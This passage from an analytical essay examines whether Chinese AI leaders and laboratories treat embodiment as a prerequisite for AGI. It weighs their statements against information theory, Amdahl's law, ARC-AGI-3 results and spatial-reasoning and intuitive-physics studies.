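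The fifth step is a problem for all AI, with or without a body. Zhang Peng imagines a model that learns from each result immediately. Developers normally train a model, fix its parameters and release it, partly because training on new experience can erase old skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, Zhang mentions it among the complaints people now make about current algorithms. If a robot forgot how to pour tea when it learned to open drawers, more practice with drawers would not help, and it would need a better learning algorithm.

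Several Chinese companies are building parts of the loop, in which AI repeatedly improves itself through physical experience, but Qian notes that nobody has yet built all of it. Alibaba has released a robot model called RynnBrain, and its affiliate Ant Group presents its own robot model, LingBot-VLA, as a step towards AGI.

### Wu's argument that human data sets a limit

Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming (吴泳铭), also known as Eddie Wu, gave the most detailed argument for why AI needs physical data in a speech in September 2025. Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* translates the speech in full. Wu said AI has advanced fastest in content creation, mathematics and coding because people defined the knowledge in those fields and expressed it in text. In most other fields, he said, AI has access mainly to people's summaries of the original facts.

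His example is a car company planning next year's model. Managers rely on customer surveys and brainstorming, and an AI that reads the surveys gets the same second-hand information. He thinks an AI with access to all the underlying data about the vehicle could design a far better car. He compares this to self-driving software, which moved from hand-written rules to learning directly from sensor data. In his view, AI must interact with the world continuously and find patterns people have missed if it is to surpass them.

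Information theory has a precise version of this limit. Let X be the facts about the world, Y everything people have recorded about them, and Z what a model learns from Y alone. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I measures how much one variable reveals about another. This result, the data processing inequality, means that no amount of clever training can extract more information about the world than the records contain. If nobody has recorded how an alloy behaves at 900°C, and nothing in the records implies the answer, a model trained only on those records cannot know it. Wu is right about that.

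But the records together contain far more than any one person knows. A model that combined all of medicine, chemistry and engineering could outperform every individual specialist without new data, so the inequality does not imply that a model trained on human records must stay below human level. Nor does it limit what can be worked out from existing knowledge. For example, mathematicians spent centuries working out what follows from the axioms of Euclidean geometry, which fit on one page.

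The inequality also stops applying once new facts reach the model by another route, which could be a robot's sensors but also a satellite, a hospital's test results or a technician typing in a measurement. Wu's own car example does not need a robot. Modern cars already record how people drive them, and a design model could read those logs from a data centre. To test a different suspension, engineers could build one and send the model the results. His argument strongly supports giving AI more raw data, but it gives much less support for giving AI a body.

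### Feedback that needs no robot

Wu exempts mathematics and code from the limit because people have written that knowledge down. This can't be the whole explanation, since people have also written down a great deal of history and philosophy. Mathematics and code also differ in that a computer can often check the answer, by running a program's tests or verifying each step of a proof. Developers can therefore run Zhang Peng's loop without a body, by having a model attempt thousands of problems and training it on the attempts that work.

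Such loops have already taken AI beyond human data. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned by playing against itself, without any human games. It then won all 100 games against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver and Richard Sutton, describes how AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated roughly 100 million more. Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, agrees with Wu that human data is running short. China Daily's *AI is entering its 'era of experience'* (2025) reports that he presented learning from experience as the next era of AI at a Shanghai conference. The experience he has in mind includes proving theorems, which doesn't require a body.

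Chinese laboratories are building software loops too. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute says it records how its agents use tools and feeds the records back into training, which it calls a "self-evolving closed loop". According to Qian, it claims that its system discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, told staff in July 2026 that the company would pursue "fully self-training" models. The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan* explains this as AI systems producing new knowledge by playing against each other. These are the organisations' own claims and plans, but they show that these developers don't think the loop has to be physical. *General Framework of AI Agents*, which uses several of ByteDance's agents as examples, proposes one design for both software agents and robots, with a language model for reasoning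 and reinforcement learning for training.

Simulation is less useful for learning new facts. A program that sorts a list correctly in training will usually do so afterwards, because the training environment is real code on a real computer, but a simulator of the physical world contains only the causes that its builders put in. An agent can practise in a simulator and may find strategies that nobody thought of, but it won't learn from it how wood actually swells in damp weather.

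Automatic checking also has limits. No quick test shows whether a business plan is sound or a legal argument will persuade a judge. That feedback comes from people and institutions, often after months or years. A robot body would hardly help, because the AI would still have to wait for their response. If slow feedback from people is what keeps AI from general competence, it is unclear why physical interaction would be the last step.

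Supporters of the staged view could answer that physical experience gives a machine a general grasp of cause and effect, which improves its reasoning about everything else. This hypothesis is reasonable, and researchers could test it by training two otherwise identical models, one with robot data and one without, and comparing them on tasks unrelated to robots. Wu's speech contains no evidence for it.

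### Does AGI wait for the last stage?

The six main speakers do not all mean the same thing when they put physical interaction late.

| Speaker | What physical interaction does | Does AGI wait for it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang Bo | Raises AI to the level of AGI | Yes |
| Zhou Bowen | Forms the final stage of AGI development | Probably |
| Andrew Yao | Teaches AI to comprehend the physical world | Unclear |
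| Zhang Yaqin | Adds a second kind of intelligence, with a biological kind to follow | Unclear, but probably not |
| Zhang Peng | Provides feedback from which a model can learn | Depends on the definition of AGI |
| Wu Yongming | Takes AI beyond human ability | No |

Wu gives the clearest account. He defines AGI as a system with human-like general cognitive abilities, calls it inevitable, and says that better coding is a necessary step towards it. He places raw physical data in a later stage, "surpassing humans", which leads to artificial superintelligence (ASI), or AI that exceeds human intelligence. A separate translation of the speech in *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025) gives the stages in the same order. About six weeks later, Wu named his three stages intelligent emergence, AGI and ASI. *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (zhangxinyue, 2025) summarises him as saying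 that the industry was entering the second stage and that AGI was already a reality. On that account, AGI can hardly depend on robots first learning from the physical world.

The passage on physical data that Hannas and colleagues quote from Wu ends with an early form of ASI rather than AGI. Readers can easily miss this because the study is subtitled "A Path to AGI", and Qian makes Wu part of what she calls an embodied closed loop to AGI. Wu does expect AI to operate physical devices before that stage, through software, but a model can switch on a factory machine without having learned through a body.

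By contrast, Hannas and colleagues translate Zhang Bo as saying that embodied intelligence will push AI to a higher level, which he identifies as AGI. In Qian's paraphrase, genuine intelligence emerges only when an agent can perceive the world, act on it and absorb the results. Zhou probably holds a similar view, but Qian's brief summary leaves this uncertain, because AGI could keep developing after it first arrives.

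Yao's phrase "embodied AGI" might suggest that other kinds of AGI are possible, or he might have added "embodied" just for emphasis. Zhang Yaqin probably sees the kinds of intelligence in his scheme as separate achievements, not all requirements for AGI. If they were all required, AGI would also have to include his biological stage, in which AI is connected to living brains, and few people use the term that way.

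Zhang Peng gave his interviewer no fixed answer. He said that AGI has no authoritative definition, and that one common view sets the bar at average human performance across a range of abilities. Researchers can work backwards from their definition to the technology they need, so "the path depends on how you define the goal". They will need something like his physical loop if the range includes cooking, but may not if it includes only computer work. He added that Zhipu has its own definition but did not give it in that answer.

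Zhipu's current plans seem narrower. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) lists the four priorities in Tang's letter as long tasks, autonomous agents, self-training and safety governance, none of which involves robots. The models Zhipu AI lists on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, cover language, vision, speech, video and web agents, but none is a robot model. Zhang may expect the hands and feet to come later. He and Tang may also mean different things by AGI, since Chinese companies often have no shared internal definition of it, as Geopolitechs observes in its post on Zhu.

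Some people in the industry now use "AGI" separately for the digital and physical worlds. Yu Qian, chairman of the self-driving company QCraft, says that AI has almost entered the AGI era in the digital world but still drives far worse than people do, in an interview about the company's move into physical AI (Li 2026, *轻舟智航董事长于骞：用更强“大脑”竞逐物理AI*). In this usage, robots extend AGI into a new area, and their slow progress is no reason to postpone a forecast of digital AGI.

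### A convenient theory for China?

Qian thinks embodied AGI appeals to people in China partly because it suits the country's resources. Many researchers at leading American laboratories expect AI to reach human level by automating AI research, starting with code, which takes enormous amounts of computing power. If they are right, China's limited access to advanced chips is a central problem. If AGI instead requires long experience of the physical world, chips matter less in the near term, and China has more time to improve its own. Its factories and its ability to deploy robots on a large scale also become advantages. Qian suggests that Chinese companies may therefore have strong incentives to develop theories of this kind.

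She thinks that the constraints, the government's interest in practical uses and real conviction probably developed together, and she does not accuse anyone of insincerity. Incentives could also shift research toward robots without changing anyone's mind. A researcher in China may be unable to test an idea that requires 100,000 advanced chips, but may find a city government eager to fund one that requires a hundred robots. The robot idea will then attract more students and companies, whatever its merits.

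Zhu is unusually open about the competition over general AI. In an interview with Yuan (*Song-Chun Zhu*, 2025), he urges China to move away from the American focus on models that need vast data and computing power, and he describes the competition as partly a struggle to control the narrative.

One reply to the resource explanation is that people with different interests have reached similar conclusions. Qian herself points out that company founders, university researchers and scientists close to the state describe much the same loop. Xu Li, who runs the AI company SenseTime, told the 2025 World Artificial Intelligence Conference that human knowledge alone may not be enough for machines to enter the physical world (SenseTime, *A Decade of AI Evolution*, 2025). This agreement is good evidence against dismissing the loop as one company's sales pitch, but much weaker evidence against a shared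 incentive, because all these people work under the same chip limits and hope for support from the same government. Their agreement is also limited, since Wu puts AGI before the physical stage and Zhang Bo puts it after.

Embodied research in China is older than the chip limits, so Chinese researchers did not invent the idea to cope with the shortage. Zhang Bo began in the 1980s and Zhu founded BIGAI in 2020, whereas the United States imposed its broad controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022. The shortage might still explain why the idea became so popular. Chinese publications on embodied AI began their sustained rise in 2023, after the controls but also just after ChatGPT appeared, so the timing fits either explanation. However, the American companies Tesla and Figure AI were developing humanoids by 2022 without any comparable shortage of chips, which suggests that better AI models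 would have drawn many Chinese companies into robotics anyway.

Embodiment also probably doesn't save much computing power. Xue and Liu argue that the pursuit of embodied generality, human alignment and world understanding has increased demand for it. In the same speech, Wu described a 380 billion yuan AI infrastructure programme and said he expected Alibaba's data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it benefits from the theory that AI must process endless physical data, whether or not China does.

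The same suspicion applies to American laboratories, whose confidence in software has causes besides the evidence. They have plenty of chips and little manufacturing, and their leading theory is that software can improve itself. Qian makes this comparison, though a reader who replied on ChinaTalk thinks it makes the two countries look too alike. The reader argues that China is working with the resources it can control, whereas Silicon Valley's investors favour software because they understand its economics and dislike unfamiliar investments.

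According to another reply on the site, good simulations, software agents and automated research might be enough for very general ability, or they might lack something that only physical experience provides. The number of founders on each side won't settle this, and it would be more informative to find out whether models that learn from robots also get better at work that involves no robot.

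## The view that AGI need not wait for robots

Several of China's leading AI developers are trying to reach AGI through models that handle language, code and images, and they either expect robots to come later or don't mention them. None has defended this approach at the same length as Zhu has defended embodiment, but the argument is easy to reconstruct. Text contains a large share of what people know. By writing code, a model can search a database, run a simulation or operate other software. Mathematics and code also provide endless practice problems whose answers a computer can check. Vision lets a model read a chart or use a screen. A system that combined all this and kept learning might do most computer-based jobs, which would make it a digital AGI without a body.

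People who hold this view can still think robots matter. They only have to believe that a machine could match people at computer-based work without first learning through a body.

### DeepSeek's bets

Liang Wenfeng (梁文锋), who founded DeepSeek in 2023, has aimed at AGI from the start. In *The Madness of High-Flyer*, a May 2023 interview with 暗涌Waves, he called language models "probably a necessary step" towards AGI and said that models with vision would follow.

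Liang's three bets are mathematics and code, multimodality, and natural language. Qian dates them to 2025, but Liang had already described them in July 2024, in an interview that ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates. He compared mathematics and code to Go because they are closed systems where a machine can check its own results and might become highly intelligent by teaching itself. He thought AGI might also need multimodality, which connects a model to the world people live in, and he left other possibilities open.

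The best evidence of Liang's current thinking is the leaked minutes of a four-hour meeting between him and investors, which began to circulate online in late July 2026. Liang has not confirmed them, but ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* relays a report that the leak made him so angry that he paused a funding round, which suggests the minutes are genuine.

In the minutes, Liang describes progress towards AGI as a staircase. Language models came first, then models that reason step by step, then software agents. The next step is continual learning, which would let a model learn a job over several weeks, as a new employee does. Models that can develop their own successors come after that, followed by embodied AI. He does not think world models matter for raising intelligence, at least at this stage, and ChinaTalk sums up his view of them as "irrelevant".

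Some of Liang's reasons appear in Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026), an English version of selected questions and answers. Liang said that DeepSeek wants each model to be useful to its own researchers first, because that helps them build the next one faster. He called this the fastest route to AGI. He sees no limit yet to the gains from making language models larger. When an investor asked whether AI would eventually have to enter the physical world, he agreed, because people need food, housing and transport more than computers. "If the goal is to meet human labour needs, embodiment is unavoidable," he said.

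Liang's order, like Zhang Bo's three stages, puts robots last. But Zhang Bo thinks a machine finally becomes intelligent through physical experience, whereas Liang expects a machine that is already highly intelligent to do most of the work of building robots. Liang argues that robotics is exhausting work for people and would be much easier with an AI that could do research. He may be right, but even a brilliant AI would still have to find out how its robots behave around real objects, and he did not explain how much of that work it could avoid.

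Accounts of DeepSeek's position on multimodality conflict. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, write that DeepSeek is moving towards multimodality because the company considers it a prerequisite for AGI. In the leaked minutes, Liang calls it a component, like web search, and not part of the main line of research. Both accounts could be true, because a finished system that does office work needs vision to read screens and diagrams, even if the hardest research problems can be solved without it.

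### What other developers said at AGI-Next

Leading figures from four AI developers spoke at AGI-Next, a summit that Tsinghua and Zhipu hosted in Beijing on 10 January 2026. DeepSeek did not attend. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates about half of the transcript, so speakers who don't mention robots in the translation may have discussed them in the part left out.

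Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, was the most explicit that embodiment comes after other steps. He wants models to combine sight, sound and touch as people do, so that AI can carry out long tasks inside phones and computers and complete whole jobs rather than fragments. "Only then can AI achieve embodiment," he said. He listed integrating the senses, remembering and continuing to learn, and self-reflection as things people still do far better than large models, but he didn't list physical action. He also suggested that computers might surpass people in some areas by combining three things they already do well: computing with stored data, programming and searching.

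Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, expects agents to move into both the virtual and the physical world, and hopes that one will eventually pour tea. His argument for robots, the best in the discussion, was that research depends on physical experiments. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, has not yet transformed drug development, he said, because researchers still have to run experiments to get feedback. He imagined AI directing robots in the laboratory and expected interesting progress over the next three to five years.

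The robot in this example is laboratory equipment that does a technician's job faster. A shortage of such robots might delay new medicines, but the AI could still plan the experiments without having learned through a body.

Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who now works at Tencent, thinks AI has already begun to teach itself and that this will progress gradually. As evidence, he said that Anthropic's Claude had written 95% of the code for the Claude project itself, though he does not work at Anthropic and gave no source. He suggested two results that would convince people a system had really learned to teach itself, a trading system that makes a lot of money and a solution to a scientific problem that people had been unable to solve. Trading does not require a robot, and neither does solving many scientific problems.

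ChinaTalk only summarises the talk by Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models. Yang wants models to learn more from the same amount of text and handle much longer inputs, which he expects to produce stronger agents. Moonshot's K2 model can call software tools two or three hundred times during a task. The summary contains nothing about robots. In early 2025, ChinaTalk quoted Yang as calling AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years.

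### Does "human work" include manual work?

Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese laboratories define AGI as "smart enough to do human work", not as a conscious or godlike machine. They heard this at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 and don't attribute it to any particular laboratory, so it is probably best read as a summary of many conversations.

The phrase is ambiguous about whether an AI must be able to carry out manual work or only know how. "Smart enough" suggests that only intelligence counts. A surgeon with a broken wrist is still smart enough to operate, and an AI without a robot body might likewise be smart enough to rewire a house. "Do human work" suggests that the AI must be able to complete the job, because people pay electricians to install lights, not just to know how.

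Those who expect AGI to make money have a reason to include manual work in their definition of it. In remarks ChinaTalk reported in early 2025, Wu Yongming said that AGI will be able to perform more than 80% of human capabilities. He added that wages make up half of the world's GDP, so AGI would create the world's largest industry. Builders, cleaners and nurses earn a good part of those wages, and an AI confined to computers could not do most of their work. But Wu's figure allows for gaps, and the quotation does not show whether manual skill could be one of them.

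Tang's version is narrower, because the jobs he described at AGI-Next take place inside phones and computers, and embodiment comes afterwards. Liang's remark about labour needs implies that an AI without robots would leave much human work undone, but he did not say a system must do that work to count as AGI. Under the definition, Chinese laboratories could therefore claim to have reached AGI without building robots first.

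### How AI research could speed itself up

If AI can take over AI research, a laboratory might reach digital AGI without training a single robot. The process would run roughly as follows:

1. A model proposes a change to the way AI systems are built or trained, and writes the code to test it.
2. Computers train a small system with the change and measure whether it performs better.
3. The model studies the result and proposes another experiment.
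4. The laboratory builds the most successful changes into the next model, which should be a better researcher.

All of this can happen in a data centre because the thing being studied is software. Drug research can't be done entirely on computers, since drugs have to be tested in patients.

Chinese organisations have automated parts of AI development. According to Qian, MiniMax claimed in February 2026 that AI was generating 80% of the new code added to its shared codebase. The Shanghai Innovation Institute's system seems to go further, because it looks for new ideas as well as writing programs. It reportedly found more than 100 network designs in two days. Neither organisation describes its work as recursive self-improvement, the usual American term for AI that develops better AI. The institute presents its research as work on agents that supports the government's targets for adopting AI.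 Qian warns that Western analysts who look only for American terms may overlook this work.

Both claims come from the organisations themselves, and neither number measures progress in research. A computer can generate new network designs by the thousand, so it matters more how many of them improve a large model. The figure for code is also easy to misread. Suppose that coding takes up a fraction p of the time in a research project, and AI makes it s times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

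1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If coding is half the work and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double its speed. If AI also chose the experiments and interpreted the results, so that it sped up 90% of the work tenfold, the project would go more than five times as fast. Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law. It explains why a company whose AI writes 80% of its code may still be far from automating its research.

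Part of the remaining time is spent waiting for experiments to run, which depends on chips. At AGI-Next, Lin estimated that the United States may have ten to a hundred times as much computing power as China, and said that meeting delivery commitments used up most of his team's share. A Chinese laboratory could automate all its programming and still wait weeks for results. Liang said another obstacle is that nobody has found a method of continual learning that really works. He still expects AI to speed up AI research, but without a single critical point at which everything changes.

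These are good reasons to doubt that the process will be fast, especially in China. But buying robots would not give a laboratory more chips, and would not obviously help solve continual learning.

### Is multimodality a concession?

Supporters of embodiment can reply that their opponents already accept that text alone is not enough. Liang bet on multimodality as well as language, and Tang wants models to integrate touch. MiniMax's chief executive, Yan Junjie, considers AGI inherently multimodal, according to Qian. Supporters can then ask why a model that must see doesn't also need to turn its head, pick things up and feel their weight.

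The reply is that a model can learn from perceptual data without having a body. It can learn from a billion photographs that people took. Developers who add images have accepted that text leaves something out, but not that the model must act to collect what is missing. Video doesn't capture touch, but a person wearing a glove with sensors could record it.

This reply is fairly convincing, but a 1963 experiment shows what it might miss. For *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior*, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein put pairs of kittens in a carousel. One kitten walked, and its movements carried the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same things. Both kittens spent the rest of their time in the dark. The kittens that walked learned to use their sight to place their paws and avoid a drop, but the passengers, which couldn't control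 what they saw, did not.

Lin described a weakness in current models that may be related. They can make out finer detail than he can but can't reliably tell left from right or front from back. An animal needs these distinctions whenever it moves, so models might well get them wrong because they have never moved. Another possible cause is that captions rarely mention direction, in which case better labels would help. Lin treated the weakness as a problem to solve in visual training and did not suggest that models needed a body.

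The kitten experiment is better evidence about robots than about AGI. The kittens that were carried could not guide their movements by sight, but they recovered after a couple of days of moving freely. This is a good reason to think that a robot must practise moving, but little reason to think that an AI must do so to learn mathematics.

Lin also said that models often get "dumber" when developers add vision, and he was pleased that Alibaba's latest model with vision roughly matched its language model. This counts against the idea that richer senses make a model more intelligent in general. If sight has not yet made models noticeably better at reasoning, it is hard to be confident that touch will. However, this is only one company's experience, and later models may benefit more.

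### Embodiment as one route among several

Huang Tiejun (黄铁军), who founded BAAI, sees embodied models as one of three routes to AGI, according to Chinese press reports from June 2023 cited by Hannas and colleagues. Another is information models, which learn from huge datasets with huge amounts of computing power, as language models do. The third is brain emulation, which would reproduce the workings of a biological brain in a computer in the hope of reproducing its abilities.

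If each of these routes could reach AGI separately, none of them is necessary. AGI would arrive by whichever route was fastest, so slow progress in robotics need not delay it. Researchers can also combine routes. Huang believes that AGI can be achieved by integrating large models with the physical world, which does not rule out other routes. Wu Zhaohui (吴朝晖), a former vice minister of science and technology, wants China to explore several paths, including embodied intelligence, groups of cooperating machines and human-machine hybrids.

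### How broad is the consensus?

Hannas and colleagues nevertheless include both Huang and Wu Zhaohui in their evidence for a "broad consensus" on embodiment. The evidence is ten entries, each about one scientist or group of co-authors. They call these a sample but don't explain how they chose them. Four entries quote people who had written a survey, a book or a definition of embodied AI, and who were therefore likely to consider the subject important. Nobody in the entries leads DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax or Zhipu, and Alibaba's chief executive appears only in a separate box.

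The ten entries also make quite different claims:

| What the quotation supports | Whose it is |
| --- | --- |
| Embodiment is crucial to AGI, or its absence holds AGI back | Liu Yang and co-authors; Lu Cewu and Wang He; Wang Yequan and Sun Aixin; Zhang Bo |
| Embodiment is the only way for AI to keep developing, with no mention of AGI | Tan Tieniu |
| Embodiment is one of several routes | Huang Tiejun; Wu Zhaohui |
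| Embodied machines will become much more capable or important | Liu Yunhao; Pu Muming |
| Large models need first principles or explicit knowledge, with no mention of a body | Zhang Yaqin |

At most four of the ten support the claim that AGI needs a body, and that count includes doubtful cases. Wang and Sun's own scheme allows for AGI without a body, and "crucial" can mean very helpful rather than necessary.

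Hannas and colleagues also state their conclusion in a weaker and a stronger form. Directly after the quotations, they say that the consensus is about the role of embodiment in China's AI programme "in principle". This weaker claim is probably right, since all the scientists seem to think embodied AI is worth pursuing, or would at least not object to it. In their recommendations, they write that a chorus of top scientists considers embodiment the "best and, perhaps, only way" to AGI. The quotations support this stronger claim much less well. On the same pages, they acknowledge that Chinese institutions are investing in multiple approaches.

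Qian finds "no single consensus path" among Chinese developers. DeepSeek puts robots after self-improving AI, MiniMax emphasises multimodal models, and ByteDance describes world models as one pathway. Zhipu's position is less clear, because Zhang Peng talks about giving a model hands and feet while Tang puts embodiment after long computer tasks. These companies train many of China's most capable models, so a survey of Chinese opinion that omits most of them leaves out the people most likely to disagree that AGI must wait for robots.

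Other prominent figures support practical uses of AI but have little interest in AGI. Qian mentions Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, who thinks China should concentrate on practical problems of development, and Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI strategy and thinks spreading AI to everyone is more important than AGI. Someone with these priorities could be enthusiastic about factory robots without having a theory of how machines become intelligent.

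Still, the embodied view that Hannas and colleagues describe does have prominent supporters in China. Their list could also have included Zhu, Zhou Bowen, and BAAI's current director, Wang Zhongyuan, who calls interaction with people in the physical world the key ability for AGI. The view is probably common among senior academics and the heads of state-backed laboratories, and less common among the companies that build language models. But neither the speakers at AGI-Next nor CSET's scientists were a random sample. It would be more informative to ask many Chinese AI researchers whether a system that had never had a body could be an AGI.

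## Whether AI without a body has reached a limit

If a machine has to learn general intelligence through a body, models without one should stop improving before they reach human level. They should stall first at reasoning about space, physical objects and cause and effect, abilities that Zhu and Zhang Bo think come from acting in the world. Physical training should also make a model better at tasks unrelated to robots. If AGI doesn't have to wait for robots, as DeepSeek assumes in its plans, models should keep improving at all these kinds of reasoning without physical training, and robot data should mostly improve robots.

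Both sides expect a language model with no physical practice to control a robot badly, so bad control is not evidence for either side. Both can also explain why models are worse than people at spatial reasoning. They disagree about whether that gap will stop closing and whether physical experience would help close it.

### Games without instructions

The fastest recent progress has been on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, designed to compare how people and machines learn something new. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains the design. Each game is a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. On each turn, the player presses one of a few keys or clicks a cell, then sees what changed. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to experiment to find out what the controls do, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The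 games contain no words or familiar symbols, though they can include simple versions of gravity and bouncing.

The score depends on how efficiently the player learns. If a typical person finishes a level in h actions and the model takes a actions, the model scores

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

for that level, so taking twice as many actions as a person earns only 25%. Later levels count for more than early ones. The foundation tried each game on ten people and kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that every person can.

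At the benchmark's release in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, which means it rarely got past the easy first level. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A model could get that score by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than a typical person, or by doing very well on some games and badly on others.

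Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, software that connects any model to the games and lets it keep notes between turns. It scored 99.9% with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. In one run with this second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Memory seems to account for much of the difference, because even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra went from 35.2% on the first harness to 96.7% on the second. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

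This makes the low early scores look less like a fundamental limit. In March, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the benchmark series, took poor results on a preview version as a sign that AI systems lacked "the autonomous learning capabilities central to human intelligence". At least part of the problem was that they had no good way to remember what they had already tried. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that some researchers attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation, which is a reason to give the 62.7% more weight than the 99.9%. Even 62.7% is a huge improvement in six months.

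The result also bears on the argument that an agent must intervene in the world to learn about causes. Astra intervened without a physical body, by pressing a key and seeing what happened. Lin Junyang had complained in January that models could not reliably tell left from right. Astra apparently got round this problem by turning the scene into something like algebra, which is probably not how an animal such as a kitten does it. One of its notes, for example, gave a character's coordinates and recorded that it was empty-handed and "facing west".

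ARC-AGI-3 therefore favours the view that AGI need not wait for robots. It counts less against Zhu's position, because he accepts virtual bodies and a character moving around a grid arguably has one.

The games test exploration but hardly any physical skill. Nothing moves until the player acts, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and some games have an Undo key. In a physical task, such as holding a wet glass, a person can't pause the glass as it slips or undo the breakage. The foundation made the games turn-based to test reasoning rather than reflexes. It does not claim that Astra is an AGI.

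The scores can't show how Astra learned to explore, either. The foundation suspects that developers trained models, deliberately or not, on puzzles from its two earlier benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the right number code for the puzzles' colours even though nobody had given it the code. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 are designed to differ from the public ones, but a developer could still make thousands of games of the same general type and train a model on them.

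### Tests of spatial reasoning

Supporters of embodiment have most reason to expect AI without a body to struggle with spatial reasoning, and models do perform much worse than people at it. Three papers test this in different ways. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026) uses a visualisation task from SpatialViz, an older benchmark. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (2026) describes scenes in words, so that a model can't fail just because it misread a picture. *Show, Don't Tell* (2026) introduces SpatialGen-Bench, which covers perception, understanding, reasoning and interaction, and lets some models answer with an image.

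| Test | Date | Best model | Its score | Human score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scenes described in words | January 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | 59.5% | 74.4% |
| SpatialViz task | March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 50.0% | About 79% |
| SpatialGen-Bench | July 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 61.0% | 87.8% |

Random guessing would score 27.3% on the first test, so Gemini 3 Flash closed about two-thirds of the gap between guessing and human performance. It and the other models did much worse when they had to rotate something mentally. *Show, Don't Tell* likewise finds that models struggle to track how objects are related when the viewpoint changes. This weakness is close to Lin's complaint and is what supporters of embodiment would expect.

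The results by category support the embodied view less well. On SpatialGen-Bench, GPT-5.4 was furthest behind people in the "understanding" category, with 44.3% against 85.7%, and closest to them in "interaction", with 69.7% against 87.6%. If lack of interaction were the main problem, one might have expected the reverse.

These results show that models had a weakness in the predicted area, but not that they had stopped improving. Only the SpatialViz task allows a comparison over time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, scored 36.25%, and GPT-5.2, released about ten months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 50%. Two scores from separate evaluations are not enough to establish a trend, but they show no sign of a stall. All the scores in the table predate GPT-6 Astra. Because the best ARC-AGI-3 score rose from under 1% to 62.7% between March and September, spatial scores from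 the first half of 2026 may already be badly out of date.

It is also unclear what would close the gap. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* lists embodied understanding among the advances that models need. But it also finds that almost all models with a reasoning mode improved when they used it, which involves no new physical experience. *Show, Don't Tell* compared general models with some specialised for spatial tasks. Two of the specialised models, SpaceR and Spatial-MLLM, scored only 45.8% and 32.8%. Cosmos3-Nano, from Nvidia's family of models for physical AI, scored 60.2%, almost the same as GPT-5.4. These models differ in so many ways that the comparison can't isolate the effect of physical data.

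### Does acting teach physics?

To isolate the effect of interaction, researchers need to train the same model with and without it. Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) did this on a small scale with toy blocks in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* They expected interaction to help, as it seems to help children.

They used Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text. It saw 10,000 pictures of simulated towers. In one task it had to say whether a tower would stand, and in others it had to say how far to move a misplaced block. One copy learned by trial and error. It gave 16 answers for each picture and received a reward for each, and the training made the better answers more likely. For a move that produced a stable tower, the reward was

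20 · e^(−d²)

where d is the block's distance from the ideal position. The other copy never tried anything and simply learned from examples of correct answers.

Both copies mastered the task they had practised. The one that learned by trial and error judged stability correctly 94.3% of the time, and the other 96.9%. When the task was to straighten the top block, both earned almost the maximum reward of 20. But when the same two models had to move a block that lay on the floor beside the tower, which takes the same calculation with larger distances, their average rewards were −0.15 and −0.26. The models trained to judge stability also did poorly on photographs of real wooden towers. They were correct 60% and 59% of the time, below the human average.

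The experiment is evidence against the idea that interaction automatically produces a general grasp of physics. But interaction may help a model retain earlier skills. An older Qwen model that learned two tasks in turn by trial and error could still do both, while a copy that learned from correct answers quickly got worse at the first task.

However, the interaction was very limited. The model named a move and received a number, but never saw what the move did to the tower. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues also tried a version with three pictures in a row, but the first two moves had already been chosen for the model, so it was in much the same position as the kitten in the basket. The model did not generalise in that version either. The researchers acknowledge that larger models or longer interaction might give a different result.

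*ICPRL* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion with longer interaction. It trains a VLM on histories of acting, seeing the consequences and revising the plan, and reports that the model can then adapt to new physical tasks without further training. Both findings could be right if a learner needs to see the results of a series of its own actions. But both concern physical tasks, and neither shows that a model which learns to handle blocks gets better at diagnosing an illness or planning a business, as the argument about AGI requires.

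### From general models to robots and back

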